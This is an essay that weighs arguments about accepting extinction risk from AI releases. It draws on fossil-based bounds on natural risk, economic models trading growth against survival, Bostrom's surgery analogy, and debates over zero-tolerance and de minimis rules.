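Humanity has a much longer record of surviving nature than of surviving its own technology. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the longer record to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes combined. The length of time humanity has survived reflects every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of, whereas adding up the known dangers might leave some out.

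They assume a constant annual rate of extinction, μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Fossils of several animal groups fit this assumption fairly well. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024), for example, finds that among even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, a species' chance of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they think the risk is probably below that too. Counting from an earlier starting point gives lower upper limits on the risk.

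| Record of survival | Annual risk probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (from fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could have distorted these figures. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to date its own fossils will find a long history, however high its risk of extinction. In their simplest model, where science depends on a single chance breakthrough, the limits rise by less than a factor of two even if the breakthrough is extremely improbable. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and so would have short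 histories. With a typical extinction time of 1,000 years and a typical wait of a million years for science, the survivors would have histories of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is at least 200,000 years long.

Humanity's survival record becomes uninformative only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop and can hardly ever develop sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the pace of human development varied. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

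Thomas thinks the correction for the shadow was unnecessary. If humans did need a long time to develop science, we learned that from fossils and history, and the long survival it implies is evidence of a low extinction rate. But the dispute hardly affects the result, since the limits are similar with or without the correction in the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find plausible.

Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for typical mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Ćirković and colleagues cite the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago as a disaster that may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people. If we had survived it only by extraordinary luck, we would expect other species to have fared worse.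 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most other great apes show no population collapse at that time, and that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, but that further technological breakthroughs will probably make weapons more devastating than today's. Humanity's first 200,000 years included no advanced AI, so surviving them is not evidence about its risk.

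Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. They assumed the one-in-a-thousand figure, and no record could confirm it.

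## The risk of not going ahead

If every AI company stopped releasing models tomorrow, humanity could still die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *Background risk* is the extinction risk that remains if an activity doesn't go ahead, and it also compounds. At a constant 0.1% a year, extinction becomes more likely than not after 693 years and is eventually certain. So anyone who rejects AI because repeated risks eventually lead to extinction has to explain why stopping would be better.

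Nobody knows how large the background risk is. Economists often use 0.1% a year, a figure that goes back to Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate policy. If the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, as the fossil record of our genus suggests, nearly all of that 0.1% would have to come from human technology.

### A gamble that could pay for itself

Nick Bostrom drew the distinction between standing and one-off risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called them "state risks" and "step risks". Living among nuclear arsenals is a standing risk. Every extra year adds to the total, so risks of this kind are a reason to hurry. Building the first superintelligent AI may be a one-off risk. The size of such a risk depends on how carefully people act and hardly at all on the date, which is a reason to prepare.

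A one-off risk can be worth taking if it reduces an ongoing one. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, so humanity can expect to survive about 1,000 years. A new technology carries a 5% risk of immediate extinction, but if that doesn't happen, it cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. Using the technology gives humanity a 95% chance of a future that lasts 10,000 years on average, so expected survival rises to 9,500 years.

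| Yearly risk after a 5% gamble | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,500 years |
| 0.05% | 1,900 years |
| 0.095% | 1,000 years (no gain) |
| 0.1% (no cut) | 950 years |
| 0.2% (the technology adds a new standing risk) | 475 years |

The result depends entirely on the claimed cut in risk, because without it the gamble only lowers the average. But the cut needn't be large, since a drop from 0.1% to anything below 0.095% is enough to raise the average.

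Many people would find the gamble less attractive than the average makes it look, because the average counts years in the distant future as fully as the next few decades. For the first 57 years, humanity's chance of still being alive is lower with the gamble than without it, even with the cut to 0.01%. With a cut to only 0.09%, it stays lower for more than 500 years.

The gain in expected survival time also doesn't reflect how low the background risk already is. If that risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, and the gamble carried a 5% risk of extinction now but otherwise cut the background risk to a tenth, expected survival time would still rise 9.5 times. But for about 50,000 years, humanity would be less likely to be alive than if it had not gambled. Hardly anyone would accept that, especially as people could use some of that time to look for a safer way to reduce the risk.

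### What a delay costs

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting a year lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1%. Waiting is therefore better whenever a year's work would reduce the one-off risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If researchers could cut that risk from 5% to 4.5% in a year, they should wait.

Suppose they can keep cutting the one-off risk by a tenth every year. The best plan is then to wait 16 years, by which time the one-off risk has fallen to 0.9%. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, is 2.5%, half what it would be if they went ahead at once.

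Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works out this trade-off for superintelligent AI. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

A lower background risk justifies a longer wait. One commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI is "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". The nearest threat he can imagine is a kind of biotechnology he expects to be many decades away. He therefore favours a coordinated pause at least that long, provided people work hard on AI safety in the meantime. If the background risk were 1 in 870,000 a year and the one-off risk again fell by a tenth each year from 5%,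 it would be worth waiting 80 years.

Delay alone doesn't reduce the one-off risk of going ahead. If safety research stops during the pause, or can't make progress without stronger models to study, that risk stays the same and humanity has faced the background risk for no gain in safety.

For a company that pauses alone, the background risk also includes its rivals' models. If it expects them to release something dangerous within a year, waiting could carry a risk far above 0.1%. Each company can make this argument honestly, but it doesn't justify what the companies do together, because much of the background risk each one cites comes from the others. An agreement to wait would reduce that risk for all of them.

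### When standing still is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), models the objection formally. "Existential catastrophe" in the paper includes extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays at its present level forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

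To illustrate this, they imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. After enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

If more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress improves the odds of long-term survival, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this version of the model, speeding up can't reduce those odds, even when it temporarily raises the risk.

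Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, a pattern called the "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about pollution.

Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1. At 1 or below, people don't shift towards safety fast enough, and the yearly risks add up without limit.

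In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, γ is 1.5, the economy grows 2% a year and the present risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for roughly 25 more years and then declines, leaving humanity with about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. A ten-year leap in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with the risks people discuss for AI, since skipping ten years avoids a total risk of about 1.1%. An AI model that provided the leap but carried a one-off extinction risk above 1.1% would make long-term survival less likely. Even a single release at the 2% risk that Häggström's imagined executive accepts would do so.

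The leap in the model also brings every technology forward together, including vaccines and other protections, whereas an AI boom might advance dangerous technologies faster than safe ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger with a case in which the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with the square of time, however fast technology advances. Humanity may then survive forever if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster.

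They also assume that governments choose the policy that is best by their own standards, and cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of that. They do not oppose regulation, and in their model growth lowers the risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

Their conclusion changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Complete stagnation is then safest. They draw on a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk because people run the same dangerous experiments sooner or later. Only skipping some of the experiments would reduce it. This model is much closer to the ruin argument about AI releases, in which the total risk depends on how many models companies release and how dangerous each one is.

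Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of a revised version that stagnation isn't perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate which minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The first point is hard to dispute, since nuclear weapons exist. But even if some technological growth lowers risk overall, a particular AI model may not reduce the standing risk enough to offset the one-off risk it adds.

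Carl Shulman raised another difficulty in a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the paper, titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. In that case, greater wealth wouldn't make them safer, and the same could be true of governments racing to build AI.

### A cut has to last

Even a large reduction in risk is worth little if it is temporary. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's expected survival is 1,000 years, and making one year completely safe adds one year to that. If the risk is 20% in every century, removing all of it for this century adds only one century to expected survival.

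The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to question whether reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People who think it does often believe that the risk is high now. But if it stays high, humanity will probably not last long enough for the vast future they want to protect. An even chance of surviving another million years requires an average risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century, whereas a risk of 0.1% a year amounts to 9.5% per century.

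Those who expect both a long future and a high present risk must therefore believe that we are living through a brief "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for this belief. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology.

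Trammell and Aschenbrenner now make risk depend on technology and believe their new model escapes the objection. It does so partly because they assume that when technology advances, a society could bring the risk below its previous level by spending all its extra wealth on safety. This seems reasonable for a danger like pandemics, where money buys vaccines and monitoring. Yampolskiy would deny it for superintelligent AI, because he thinks no amount of spending will keep such systems under control.

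The same demand applies to anyone who defends an AI gamble by pointing to the background risk. They must show that the AI would reduce that risk and that the reduction would last for centuries, despite whatever people or AI systems invent next.

### Trading survival for wealth

Other defences of AI rely on the prosperity it could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, consumption grows by 10% a year while people run AI and doesn't grow otherwise, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. People choose how long to run it before switching it off.

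Jones compares the gain with the risk by putting a dollar value on a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that it is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing it costs about 6% of consumption, less than the 10% that AI would add. As people become richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs 10% of consumption, as much as AI adds.

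How soon this happens depends on γ. The table gives Jones's results at a risk of 1% a year.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is 10%, so people should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up". The results are still useful because they show that a modest change in an unknown quantity can determine whether a 33% risk of extinction is worth taking.

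When γ is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a large risk. In this respect Jones's model supports the case for refusing to go ahead, without treating extinction as infinitely bad.

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) makes the more realistic assumption of 2% growth without AI, which weakens the case for taking the risk. In one of his cases, the best period for running the AI falls from 37 years to 15. He also adds the option of pausing to make the AI safer. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pause, it reaches 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after thirteen.

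Pauses of this length are worthwhile in his model when people care a lot about the future or when extra wealth loses its value slowly. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code he used to find the best pause length, so those results are only rough.

Jones makes one important exception to his caution, for AI that leads to medicine that greatly extends life. Its benefits are then "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern years of life. Extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, so the tolerable risk can be large even when γ is high.

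### Roulette or surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rests on this exception. Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is like having risky surgery for severe heart disease, not like playing Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. Likewise, around 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes.

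In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left rather than 40, the limit is 33%.

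Bostrom then allows for delay, and finds that waiting is best when the initial risk is high and safety research is making useful progress. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. In his model, if the risk is extremely high and never falls, it is best never to launch. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use.

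These delays are much shorter than in the earlier example because Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals. A life expectancy of 40 years means a risk of death of about 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the assumed background risk of extinction. Suppose safety research again cuts the one-off risk by a tenth each year. Someone who wanted to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive would launch once the risk had fallen to about 20%, while someone who wanted humanity to survive would wait until it was about 1%.

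The main disagreement is therefore about whose survival matters. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, the loss of all future generations is no reason to wait. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he was examining one element of a more complicated ethics and wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. A critic there expected people to quote the paper as support for speeding up anyway.

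Häggström prefers to argue about AI without relying on future generations, because AI might kill everyone now alive. Bostrom's argument directly challenges this, since those people will die anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom is right that a ruin argument should count ordinary deaths, which are an enormous loss. But average lifespan is a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept. If superintelligence arrived only after 175 releases, each with a 2% risk of extinction, the series would still be worth the risk under Bostrom's simplest model. Humanity would have a 97% chance of dying out, and the few outcomes with very long lives would account for the whole gain. His later models give less weight to far-future years or to additional years of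 life, and he reports that high risks are still often worth accepting.

The surgery comparison also assumes that one operation cures the disease. If each new AI model is another operation, the patient needs to know the combined risk of all the operations. A surgeon also asks for consent first, as Häggström's taxi driver does.

### Famine and Russian roulette

Supporters of genetically modified crops raised a similar objection, that refusing the crops would leave people hungry. Taleb and his co-authors called this argument deceitful and compared it to telling the poor that Russian roulette is a way out of poverty.

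Taleb and his co-authors think hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policies, so there are safer ways to reduce it than GMOs. They say the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol fuel, and that this corn could have fed two-thirds of a billion people. Supporters of GMOs also pointed to golden rice, which scientists had modified to help with vitamin A deficiency. Taleb and his co-authors reply that ordinary vitamin supplements in food could do the same.

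This reply is strong if the crops could cause ruin. A famine is terrible, but humanity can recover from it, and people who can end hunger in other ways don't need to risk ruin. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that offers economic growth in exchange for a risk of extinction.

The ruin argument is less convincing when refusing also carries a risk of ruin. A poor man who declines to play Russian roulette is still alive and can look for work, but a world that declines AI still faces the risk of nuclear war. Taleb and his co-authors could answer that they prefer removing the source of a threat to countering it with new technology. Disarmament treaties, for instance, could reduce the risk of nuclear war without a more capable AI model. But nobody can remove the cause of an asteroid impact, and countries may refuse to disarm.

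They also compare overreacting to a local danger with "undergoing dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth", whereas Bostrom's patient has a fatal disease. Both comparisons can be fair, because ageing is fatal to every individual but doesn't threaten the species. The natural risk of extinction is so low that humanity could wait thousands of years until going ahead is safer. The case for going ahead soon to save the species therefore rests on the human-made part of the background risk, which is the part we know least about.

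### Two exceptions to the rule

"On extinction risk over time and AI" argues that humanity must stop accepting extinction risks now. It still allows AI development if AI would convincingly lower the total risk of extinction, perhaps by helping countries move to clean energy or reduce their nuclear arsenals. The author doubts that AI would lower other risks enough to offset its own but thinks the possibility is worth investigating.

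With this exception, the rule no longer forbids every risk of extinction, only an increase in the total risk. A developer could then justify releasing a dangerous model by showing that it would prevent a greater danger, so the decision would depend on evidence about the background risk. The amended rule is better because a ban that made extinction more likely would defeat its own purpose. Developers could abuse it, however, so they should have to show that the promised reduction in risk is likely and that no safer method could achieve it.

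According to the post, risking extinction can also be acceptable if the alternative is worse. Its example is the fear among American AI companies that China will use AI to impose a permanent, worldwide dictatorship like the one in Orwell's *1984*. Someone who thought this likely, and life under such a government worse than no life at all, might accept some risk of extinction to prevent it.

To justify a release on these grounds, the company would need evidence that the dictatorship is likely, that it would last, and that this model would make it less likely. A race could just as easily raise the risk of both extinction and dictatorship, because hurried developers take less care and the winner could become the dictator. The argument also applies to every later model while the rivalry lasts, so anyone who accepts it should count the extinction risk of the whole race.

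## From certain ruin to a rule of zero

Even if a long series of risky releases would almost certainly end in extinction, it doesn't follow that the first release is wrong, because a hundred releases can be too many when five are not. *Zero tolerance*, the rule that no single act may carry any risk of extinction, therefore needs a further argument. Some of its defenders say that extinction is infinitely bad, so no chance of it is worth taking. Others say that anyone who accepts a small risk once will have no grounds for refusing the same risk next time.

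### Infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Flood damage that takes ten years to repair therefore counts for much more than damage that takes a month. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as an infinite harm. They also assume the possible gains are always finite, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outweighs a cure for every disease.

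But extinction is infinitely bad by this measure only if humanity would otherwise last forever. If we would die out in a million years anyway, the loss covers only those million years. With a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity lasts another 1,000 years on average, so the expected loss is finite too. Taleb and colleagues can't easily assume an endless future, since they accept that even nature carries some risk of mass extinction.

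If the future is endless, permanent gains are also infinite. A cure for cancer that people used forever would prevent infinitely many deaths. The calculation would then include both an infinite loss and an infinite gain, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to rank the options. Suppose one AI model carries a 50% risk of extinction and another carries a risk of one in a billion. Both have an infinite expected loss, so they come out as equally bad. Releasing neither also has an infinite expected loss, because the background risk of extinction remains. Every option carries some risk of extinction, so a rule that allows no such risk would forbid them all.

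A defender could repair the rule by requiring us to choose whichever option has the lowest probability of extinction, and to consider other benefits and harms only to break ties. This rule correctly prefers the one in a billion risk to the 50% risk. However, it is no longer a zero tolerance rule, because it would require us to take the smallest available risk, even if that meant releasing a dangerous model to prevent a greater danger.

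The repaired rule also lets the tiniest difference in extinction risk override everything else. If preventing a famine raised the probability of extinction by one in 10³⁰, a government would have to let millions starve. Some unattractive result of this kind is hard to avoid. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. A reckless theory requires us to give up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something vastly better. A timid theory allows us to pass up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Putting extinction risk before everything else is an extreme form of timidity. It isn't irrational for that reason alone, but its supporters should admit how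 much harm it could require us to accept.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad would also leave us open to absurd threats. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that paying him can still have the higher expected value. If he threatened to end the world instead, someone who considered extinction infinitely bad could not dismiss the threat just because it was extremely improbable.

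### Crossing the road

Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle allows people to cross roads, despite the common objection that it would forbid this because nothing is ever totally safe. Pedestrians reduce the risk by looking both ways. More importantly, a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic ends one life, which would have ended eventually, and the mistake doesn't spread. Other people may even learn from it. Taleb and colleagues call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking your own life with risking civilisation.

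This is a good answer about the pedestrian's own death, but Häggström means the danger that crossing a street could set off a chain of events ending in a global catastrophe. His example is Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to the start of the First World War. He thinks the chance of causing a global catastrophe each time he crosses a street is above 10⁻³⁰. That harm would spread, so pointing out that traffic accidents stay local doesn't answer him.

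Taleb and colleagues reply to a similar worry, that scratching your nose might end life on Earth through the "butterfly effect". They say the effect belongs to systems with only a few variables. A system as large as the Earth has vast numbers of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, so a small disturbance can have large effects only under specific conditions, if at all. They add that nature has survived trillions of small variations.

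These are good reasons to think the risk from a scratched nose is extremely low, but they can't show that it is zero. In Europe in 1914, a small event could have enormous consequences, and Taleb and colleagues say that modern connections make such cascades more likely. The record of nature is also too short to exclude every risk. A trillion variations a day for three billion years makes about 10²⁴ of them. By the rule of three, surviving them all rules out only risks above about 3 in 10²⁴ per variation, so a risk of 10⁻³⁰ is still possible.

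If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance that scratching your nose will cause it is enough to forbid scratching your nose. Taleb and colleagues make the general point that when we expect a probability to be zero but aren't certain, the uncertainty also produces infinities. To avoid this, they have to treat some probabilities as practically zero. Which risks are acceptable then depends on where they draw that line, rather than on the loss being infinite.

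The argument from repetition does not rule out crossing roads. If eight billion people each cross one street a day, and each crossing has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of causing extinction, the combined risk is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ a year. At that rate, it would take more than ten million times the present age of the universe for the chance of extinction from this cause to pass 50%.

### Is the principle paralysing or incoherent?

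The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulations also create risks, so a principle against creating risks forbids the regulations it demands. It threatens to paralyse us by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". He thinks people find it helpful only because they focus on some risks and overlook others. He doesn't object to weak versions, which merely permit us to act against a danger before the evidence is decisive.

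Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Their principle applies only to ruin, so it can often give a clear answer. If a new crop might destroy the world's food supply and banning it would cost farmers some income, the principle favours a ban. This answers Sunstein's objection whenever only one option could cause ruin. But sometimes both could, as when an AI model might cause extinction but might also prevent a nuclear war. A rule against any risk of ruin then forbids both using the model and going without it, which leaves us paralysed again.

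The philosopher Martin Peterson went further and tried to prove that precaution conflicts with rational choice. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) uses two theorems to argue that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means bad enough to call for precaution.

One theorem concerns a rule that an option less likely to be fatal is always better, and that options equally likely to be fatal are equally good. Suppose two policies carry the same risk of extinction, but famine is likely under one and unlikely under the other. Under the rule, they are equally good. But Peterson also requires that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, which favours the policy that makes famine less likely. Someone who cares about extinction can avoid this contradiction by using other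 harms and benefits to break ties.

His other theorem therefore uses a weaker rule, which says nothing about ties. It favours the option less likely to be fatal only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their probabilities are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough. Peterson shows that even this rule conflicts with three other conditions taken together:

- Preferences must put all the options in a consistent order.
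- If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we should not prefer the other one.
- If ordinary outcomes become somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that a supporter of precaution has no reason to accept the Archimedean condition. The principle treats catastrophes as different in kind from ordinary losses, so there need not be an exact rate of exchange between them. He also points out that many people consider precaution most important when we can't list the possible outcomes, whereas the theorem assumes that we can.

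Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves more general versions of both theorems, in which some probabilities and some values can't be compared. This makes it harder to save the principle by saying that catastrophes and ordinary losses have no common measure. But some forms of precaution are still consistent. The repaired rule ranks options by their probability of extinction and uses everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by the next. It violates the Archimedean condition because no other benefit can make up for a higher probability of extinction.

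A more moderate rule may not rank options consistently. A government might have to choose among 1,001 designs for an AI model, each slightly more useful than the one before and with an extinction risk higher by one in two million. If it ignores differences in risk below one in a million, it will prefer each design to the previous one. But the last design is riskier than the first by 1 in 2,000, which is too large a difference to ignore under this rule, so the government will also prefer the first to the last, and its preferences will be circular. Repetition causes the same difficulty, since many differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does.

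### If once, why not again?

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for refusing extinction risks without relying on infinite costs. If you think such a risk can sometimes be reasonable, you might have accepted the first nuclear test, then the first powerful particle accelerator, and you might now accept the next AI model. You will probably accept more risks later, because you are "open to reason" and people will keep giving you reasons. Eventually one of the risks will kill everyone. Since near-certain extinction is unreasonable, there must be a point after which people accept no further risk.

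The post argues that people must draw the line now rather than after a few more useful models. Anyone willing to postpone it once can be persuaded to postpone it again, and if people postpone it indefinitely, there is no line. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a turn. The player's chance of surviving is about 1 in 83 million, so raising the prize to a billion dollars would hardly help.

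This is a good argument against accepting every risk that resembles one we have already accepted. But we could reject that policy and still accept some risk, for example by accepting five releases and refusing the sixth. The post seems to exclude this because the sixth release may be no more dangerous than the first. That similarity requires us to treat the two alike only if our rule ignores how much humanity has already risked.

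Suppose governments set a ceiling of 1% on the cumulative risk, and each release carries a risk of 0.2%. The first five releases go ahead, with a total risk just under 1%, but the sixth is blocked because it would take the total above the ceiling. This ends the regress without requiring any single release to have zero risk.

Past risks may be irrelevant to whether to accept a new one. A driver's earlier drinks are a reason to refuse another because the alcohol is still in her blood, but a risk that humanity has survived has no such lasting effect. When the sixth release comes up, the first five can do no further harm (assuming their danger has passed), so refusing the sixth avoids only its own 0.2% risk. If the benefits of the first release justified that risk, and the sixth offers just as much, someone who looks only at the future should accept the sixth too. The regress therefore does succeed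 against people who judge each release entirely on its own risks and benefits.

The alternative is to choose a whole plan before the first release. Releasing five models and then stopping provides their benefits at a total risk of 1%. Never stopping makes extinction certain, and never starting gives up all the benefits. A person can reasonably prefer to release five and stop, but she then has to carry out the plan even though one more release will always look nearly harmless. People do something similar when they keep a promise after they have already received what they wanted in return.

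The post's claim about postponement is a prediction about how people behave, since people who can move a line won't necessarily always do so. The prediction is still plausible enough to be the best argument for zero tolerance.

### Why zero might be easier to keep

A defender of a rule of zero can say that ceilings work in theory but get raised under pressure. By the time a sixth model is ready, its developer has spent heavily on it, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. The officials who have to refuse will hear that the first five releases were perfectly safe. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 1.2% will seem a small concession, and so will the next increase.

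Officials could also allow more releases without openly raising the ceiling. If experts lower their estimate from 0.2% to 0.16% per release, six releases fit under the same 1% instead of five. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, so it would be hard to prove that the experts had lowered their estimate for the wrong reasons. NASA's managers became less cautious in a similar way when they came to treat O-ring damage as normal.

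A rule of zero leaves less room for this kind of bargaining. A smoker who can't stick to two cigarettes a day may find it easier to smoke none, because he never has to decide whether today is an exception. Similarly, a government might fail to hold a 1% limit but be able to enforce a complete ban. If so, zero tolerance would be the better policy, even though the regress doesn't prove that every risk is unreasonable.

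This defence works much better for a ban on something visible than for a ban on risk. A smoker knows whether he has lit a cigarette, but no developer can certify that a model's extinction risk is exactly zero, and Häggström says we can never reduce risk to zero. Officials who tried to enforce zero risk would have to decide which risks were low enough to count as zero. Companies could then press them to raise that threshold from one in a trillion to one in a billion, just as they might press for a higher ceiling.

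Governments could avoid the problem by banning a recognisable activity, such as training any model above a certain size. Inspectors could then check compliance without estimating the probability of extinction. But the argument for such a ban would be that it keeps the total risk low more reliably than a ceiling does, so the argument would fail if the ban raised the total. It would not depend on the claim that every probability above zero is intolerable.

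### Risks too small to count

If a zero rule has to treat some risks as zero, it needs a cut-off. The *de minimis* principle, which says we may ignore sufficiently small risks, is much older than the debate about AI. Kosonen traces a version of it to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin game whose average prize is infinite. He said people should count very improbable cases as nothing.

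Later writers disagreed widely about what counts as very improbable. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. His contemporary Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion.

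Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 is also the figure Taleb and colleagues use as their example of an unsustainable risk. The two uses are compatible. A man of 56 can sensibly ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, but the same risk every day gives him a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which may well be worth insuring against.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, consider several other ways to choose a cut-off. One is to ignore a human-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. For extinction, that might mean ignoring anything below 1 in 870,000 a year. But some natural risks are worth reducing, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas, and the rule can't be applied to dangers that have no natural counterpart. Another suggestion is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish scientifically whether the harm had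 happened. Taken literally, this would mean ignoring the risk of extinction, because no scientists would be left to establish that it had happened.

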